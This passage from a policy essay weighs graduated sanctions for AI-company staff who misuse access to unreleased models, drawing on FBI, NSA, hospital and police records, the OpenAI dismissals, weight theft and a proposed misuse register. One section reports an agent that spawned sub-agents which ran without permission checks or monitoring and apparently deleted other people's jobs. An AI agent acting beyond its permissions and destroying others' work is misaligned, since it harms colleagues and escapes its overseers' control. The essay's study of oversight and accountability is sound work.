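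Korbak's account doesn't fit the usual idea of whistleblowing, because OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to METR. Whistleblower law protects people who report a problem, and it may not help someone whose employer dislikes how they carried out an authorised task. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. That would matter a good deal under a confidentiality rule, but it wouldn't make an evaluator a protected recipient under whistleblower law.

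An employee who raised a concern internally is in a stronger position, but under both Californian statutes they must first show that the protected report contributed to their dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A published scale of sanctions and a record of how it had treated other people would help an honest employer prove this, and would make it harder for a dishonest one to present retaliation as ordinary discipline.

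Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from speaking up before any retaliation occurs. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a June 2024 open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. OpenAI was also facing criticism at the time for agreements that stopped departing staff from disparaging it.

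Casar and his colleagues want Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A company could extend such a promise to staff who share information with evaluators that the statutes leave out, but staff could rely on it only if it named the evaluators and said what they were allowed to see.

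## What the cases share and what graduated sanctions for model access would need

The dismissals at OpenAI are hard to judge because the company has published so little about its rules and reasons. The older institutions left a fuller record, but few of them measured whether their penalties worked.

| Setting | Controls | How offences came to light | Penalties | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
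| FBI | Default setting, written reasons, prior approval | Audits by Justice Department lawyers | Three steps for negligence; a separate process for anything worse | Failure rate fell from 9.4% to under 1% | Controls and penalties overlapped |
| NSA | Audits, some automatic blocks | Audits, polygraph tests, confessions, a victim | Varied by employer | None | Seven of nine civilians left before discipline |
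| US hospital trial | Software that checked who opened records | The same software | A warning email, with discipline postponed | 2% reoffended, against 40% without the email | Nobody faced a second step |
| Nottingham hospitals | Access logs | A lawyer's question, then an audit | First warning to dismissal, by gravity | None | 16 months before discovery |
| US police | Logs, with little review until 2026 | Mostly victims | Different in each agency | None | No consistency, and chiefs offended too |
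| US tax service | Access only for assigned work | Inspector general's investigations | Dismissal proposed for most offences | None | Cases took 464 days on average |
| US Social Security | Monitoring, yearly signed statements | Monitoring and complaints | Fixed minimums, by gravity | None | Managers chose milder categories |
| AI companies | Approval for access to weights, partial monitoring | News reports, users, company checks | No published scale | None | Very few known cases |

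Misuse measurably fell in two of these cases. At the FBI, about three quarters of the decline came after new controls were introduced but before the penalties were, and the rest came while both were in force. In the hospital trial, the software monitored everyone equally, so the difference in misuse came from contacting the individual. In the other cases, nobody made a comparison good enough to show what the dismissals and suspensions prevented.

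The FBI's controls also made its penalties more certain. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff note that at least three people now review every search labelled as a US-person query. In Becker's terms, this review brings the chance of detection close to 100% for correctly labelled searches, so even a small penalty should deter some misuse.

Institutions have hardly ever used the higher steps. By the time of the Inspector General's review, nobody at the FBI had gone beyond the first step. Two Social Security employees received a heavier penalty after a lighter one, but that only happens when the first penalty has failed. A fair judgment of the first step would also have to count the people who stopped offending after it, and Social Security had no central record of violations to count them from. The evidence for responding promptly to a first offence is therefore much better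 than the evidence for the later steps.

### Can a reviewer recognise misuse?

A reviewer of record searches can compare the records an employee opened with the cases that employee was working on. A nurse who opens the chart of a patient on another ward would need to explain why. Reviewers of research prompts have no similar list of cases to check against, and an honest tester's request can read exactly like a malicious one.

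An AI company could create the missing list by making staff register a purpose before they open a model without safeguards. A reviewer would check whether the session fits that purpose, which is easier than guessing whether a prompt is malicious. Police experience suggests that the purpose must be specific and that someone must check it, since officers typed "suspicious" as a reason or entered the number of a closed case.

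Some breaches need very little interpretation because a log can show that an employee opened a restricted model with no registered purpose, changed a logging setting or copied a file of weights. A published scale would be fairest if built around such acts. It would still catch honest people, as the FBI found when staff ran 49 otherwise proper searches without the new approval, which is a good reason to keep the first penalty mild.

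### Harm that stays done, and staff who can leave

Most unlogged queries, like most snooping, do so little harm that an employer can start with a mild penalty. The same applies when an employee misuses a model without safeguards, but only if someone notices the misuse in time. Stealing weights does too much harm for a mild first penalty.

The threat of dismissal is also weaker where rivals are hiring. An engineer who earns $600,000 a year and finds an equally good job two months after being dismissed would lose $100,000 in pay. A police officer who earns $80,000 and has to leave policing for a job that pays $55,000 would lose as much in four years, and would keep losing pay after that. The engineer may also forfeit shares, but a rival eager to hire them can make up for that.

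Losing model access while keeping the job might worry some researchers more than these sums suggest, because they joined the company to study the models. Nobody has tested this. Removing access would at least keep them at the company, which could still impose a second sanction.

### Leaders who exempt themselves

The police chiefs who tracked former partners had nobody above them in the department to stop them. An AI company has two groups in a similar position. Executives can order an exception to a rule, and the security staff who run the monitoring may be able to switch it off for themselves.

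Congress dealt with one version of this problem at the FBI by barring political appointees from approving batch searches and certain sensitive ones. Searches for politicians and journalists need the Deputy Director's approval. Paul Abbate, who held that post until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had refused several, some because of how they would look and some because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. But the FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so the Inspector General could not examine them. An AI company that wanted to know whether its approvers ever refused a senior person would have to record refusals.

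Since October 2023, the FBI's yearly assessment of each field office's leaders has covered how well they monitor compliance, and the result can affect their bonuses and promotion. The Inspector General couldn't tell whether this had improved anyone's searches.

Outside review is probably the most important protection, but its value depends on what the reviewers receive. The Justice Department's lawyers cannot log in to the FBI's search systems. They work from logs the FBI sends them every week, and for about a decade they did not notice a filter that left no record.

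This suggests that an AI company should send a copy of its logs, and of every exemption from logging, to people its executives can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor. Exemptions should also expire, as the FBI's approvals do after at most 180 days, so that an old one can't quietly become permanent. If the chief executive breaks the rules, the board would have to decide the penalty, because no employee could credibly do it.

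### When an agent acts in someone's name

A search log usually shows what a person typed, but at AI companies, agents now do much of the work recorded under an employee's name. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, something they would have refused outright a year earlier.

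An incident that thezvi describes from Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard it can be to assign blame. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, which ran without the usual permission checks or monitoring because of some outdated instructions. One apparently deleted other people's jobs by accident, which is how the company noticed and shut it down.

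The employee may have been careless to give the agent such a loosely defined task. But the company had left the employee unmonitored and the old instructions in place, and nobody told the agent to delete anything. Disciplining the employee as if they had deleted the jobs by hand would be unfair and would not fix the instructions.

Often the record doesn't show who started a chain of agent actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of one agent that passes a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent, but not the first or the person who set the task. In a 2026 survey cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Frontier AI companies may do better than the average organisation, but they also run far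 more agents.

Keeping more ordinary logs won't fully solve this. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that audit logs and a trace of which event caused which cannot, in general, show which actions an agent took under a particular person's authority. The system has to record that authority as the work happens. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would therefore record with every logged action who acted, for whom and with what permission.

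Companies can also limit what an agent can do in an employee's name. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems in which the agent never holds the employee's password. An intermediary keeps the password, checks that the employee has permitted each request, and carries it out. If the employee loses access, the agents' permission can end at the same time. Without such an arrangement, a suspended engineer's agents might keep working.

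With a good record of what happened, a reviewer could judge the employee by what they told the agent to do, what limits they set and which warnings they ignored, more than by the number of breaches. The FBI's batch tool could turn one bad decision into thousands of improper searches, and an agent can do the same. If the scale counted every action as a separate offence, a single careless decision might take an employee from retraining to dismissal.

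Apollo Research wants insider-risk programmes to cover models, since a model has authorised access and can cause harm unintentionally. That makes sense for access limits and monitoring. But an agent has no salary or career to lose, so graduated penalties have to apply to the people who instruct agents and the managers who decide what agents may access.

### Three incidents under one set of steps

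The scale below is invented and follows the FBI's closely. Its last row is an addition for harm that cannot be undone.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First negligent breach in 24 months | No access to unreleased models until the employee has retrained and signed a statement that they understand the rule |
| Second | The same, and then a colleague must approve every session for two weeks to a year |
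| Third | No access while a senior manager from another department reviews the employee's whole record and decides whether to restore it |
| Reckless or deliberate breach | Immediate loss of access and a disciplinary investigation, which can end in anything from a final warning to dismissal |
| Deliberately taking weights, or using a model to commit a serious crime | Immediate loss of access, dismissal once the company has confirmed the facts, and referral to prosecutors |

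Announcements of sanctions need careful wording. When the FBI announced its steps in 2023, Straight Arrow News' *FBI creates new penalties for agents who misuse warrantless surveillance* reported that any further incident within 24 months could lead to indefinite loss of access or dismissal. The Inspector General later described a much milder second step. An employee who read only the announcement might have feared an honest mistake more than the procedures justified.

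Suppose a researcher turns off logging because it slows down a long experiment. The model has its ordinary safeguards. The researcher thought the rule applied only to work with customer data, and the training material is vague. This is negligence, so the researcher retrains, signs the statement and regains access within days.

Four months later the researcher turns off logging again, for the same reason. If an old script did it without their noticing, they have been negligent again, and a colleague will have to approve their sessions for a while. But if they changed the setting themselves, they knew the rule and ignored it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff give repeated failure to follow policy after counselling as an example of conduct the FBI refers for a misconduct investigation. The company should refer this case for investigation too. If nothing suggests that the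 researcher was hiding anything, several months without access and a final warning seem about right.

The company also bears some responsibility for the second incident. After the first, it could have changed the system so that no one person could turn off logging, which would probably have prevented the second.

If the only penalty for running an unlogged session is some retraining for the employee, anyone planning something worse will turn off the log first and accept the smaller penalty. The system should therefore block unlogged use of any model without safeguards, and getting around that block should count as a deliberate breach even the first time.

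An employee who tests a model that has no safeguards might use it one evening to look for weaknesses in their landlord's website. They know this isn't part of their job, so the steps for negligence don't apply. The company should end their access the same day and read the rest of their sessions, which the Florida hospital failed to do with its clerk.

The penalty should then depend on what the employee did. Delaney and colleagues judge the danger of an internal model by what it adds to the models the public can already use, and that test is useful here. If the employee had only asked for help with a letter to the landlord, any public model could have helped just as well, and a final warning and a few months without access would be enough. Looking for ways into a real person's website with a model that won't refuse is grounds for dismissal. If the employee went on to break in, the company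 should refer the case to prosecutors.

Finally, an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model to a personal drive. Retraining would not help, because the engineer already knows that copying them is forbidden. Requiring approval for the engineer's next session would guard against a second copy, but the first is already out of the company's control. Dismissal alone is too small a threat. If a buyer would pay $5 million, even certain dismissal at a cost of $500,000 would not deter someone who cared only about money.

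Before confronting the engineer, the company should close their accounts, preserve the logs, look for earlier copying and call the police or the FBI. Google did this in nearly the opposite order with Linwei Ding, who kept his access for three weeks after signing a promise. Speed matters more here than in the other two incidents because investigators may be able to recover the drive before the engineer passes it on.

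Employees sometimes copy weights through carelessness rather than theft. If an engineer's backup script puts weights in the wrong folder on the company's own servers and nothing has left the company's systems, the first step of the sanctions is enough.

In all three incidents the employee should get the charge in writing, a chance to respond and an appeal, with pay continuing in the meantime. Anyone who approved the work should also be held accountable. In the year after RISAA, an FBI attorney approved a form for seven searches related to the media without reminding the user that the Deputy Director also had to agree. The user ran the searches without the Deputy Director's permission. Penalising only the user would have ignored the attorney's part in the mistake.

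### Controls alone, or penalties as well?

Anthropic's missing filters are a good argument for relying on controls alone. According to The Next Web, a flag meant for internal use left about 50,000 contractors without biological-weapons filters for eleven months, over some 133 million exchanges. Threatening the contractors with sanctions would not have corrected the flag. Controls also work on careless people and on agents. And a company can test a control by paying someone to try to defeat it, as Delaney and colleagues recommend, but it can't test the threat of dismissal that way.

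People who favour penalties can reply that somebody has to set the flag, and somebody has to hold the access that the controls deny to everyone else. Controls also fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, as Delaney and colleagues themselves warn. The newsletter savvymonk reports that Anthropic acknowledged in early 2026 that it had not tested its monitoring system from end to end. In the hospital trial, even perfect monitoring did little until somebody contacted the employees.

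That trial is also the best argument for adding individual penalties. A single email required almost no resources, went only to people who had broken the rule, and left everyone else's access unchanged, whereas prior approval slows down every honest user. Penalties can also be applied to people who have legitimate access and deliberately misuse it, the group against whom controls are weakest.

Defenders of controls can fairly reply that the email threatened nothing and that the FBI's first step is mostly training. If a notice that somebody has seen the misuse is enough, a company could build it into its monitoring software and never discipline anyone. But four employees in the trial ignored the email, and more might do so once they learned that ignoring it had no consequences. The disagreement is about what should happen to the few people who ignore a notice, and neither side has data on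 them.

Such data would be hard to collect. If 2% of people reoffended after a warning, as in the hospital, and the threat of a second step halved that rate, a trial would need about 2,300 offenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No AI company is likely to have that many. A company that adopts the higher steps will do so because they seem fair and sensible, and it should say so.

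### Penalties that outlast the job

If an employee can escape discipline by resigning, the obvious remedy is a penalty that still applies after they leave. Security clearances already work this way. The NSA Office of the Inspector General records that the service member who looked up an ex-girlfriend was penalized, and also that he was recommended not to receive a clearance, which could have kept him out of many later jobs.

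Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for lasting penalties at AI companies. Acharya and Delaney come closest by advising the industry to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research. In the United States, a scientist needs federal approval, based on an FBI check, before working with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A similar rule for access to model weights would let the government withdraw approval from someone who had misused them, even if that person changed employers.

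But many AI researchers are not American citizens, and non-citizens generally can't hold a US security clearance. A separate approval for model access could be open to them, but officials would then decide who may work on the most advanced AI. They might refuse people for their politics or nationality. An honest system could still be slow, and it would miss some of the people it was meant to stop. Delaney and colleagues think that even world-class vetting cannot eliminate insider risk.

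A professional licence, like a police officer's certification, would give the decision to a specialist board with published rules and appeals. But police officers do roughly the same job everywhere, whereas people with privileged access to models include engineers, biologists, contractors and executives. Licensing all of them would require a large scheme to deal with a small number of offenders.

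AI companies could share a register of people who have misused access. Under a similar system, American brokerage firms must tell their regulator within 30 days why a registered employee left, and the next firm can look up the reason. An agreement among rivals not to hire certain people can break competition law, but AI companies might reduce that risk by having an independent body keep the register and leaving each company to make its own hiring decisions.

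The OpenAI dismissals suggest a more serious objection to a register. If one had existed in October 2026, OpenAI could have listed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" that they denied and the company had not publicly explained. So few companies build frontier models that being listed might have ended their careers in the field. Employees who saw that happen would be even more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators.

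A narrower register would be easier to defend. It could list people only after an independent panel found that they had deliberately taken weights or misused a model that lacked safeguards. Each entry could expire after a fixed time, like the Utah detective's 18-month suspension, and could bar the person from that kind of access without barring them from a job. Companies would also have to finish investigating employees who resigned, or the worst offenders would leave with clean records.

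Even then, the register would make a difference only when an employer consulted it. Ding, for example, had already founded his own company in Shanghai when Google first questioned him.
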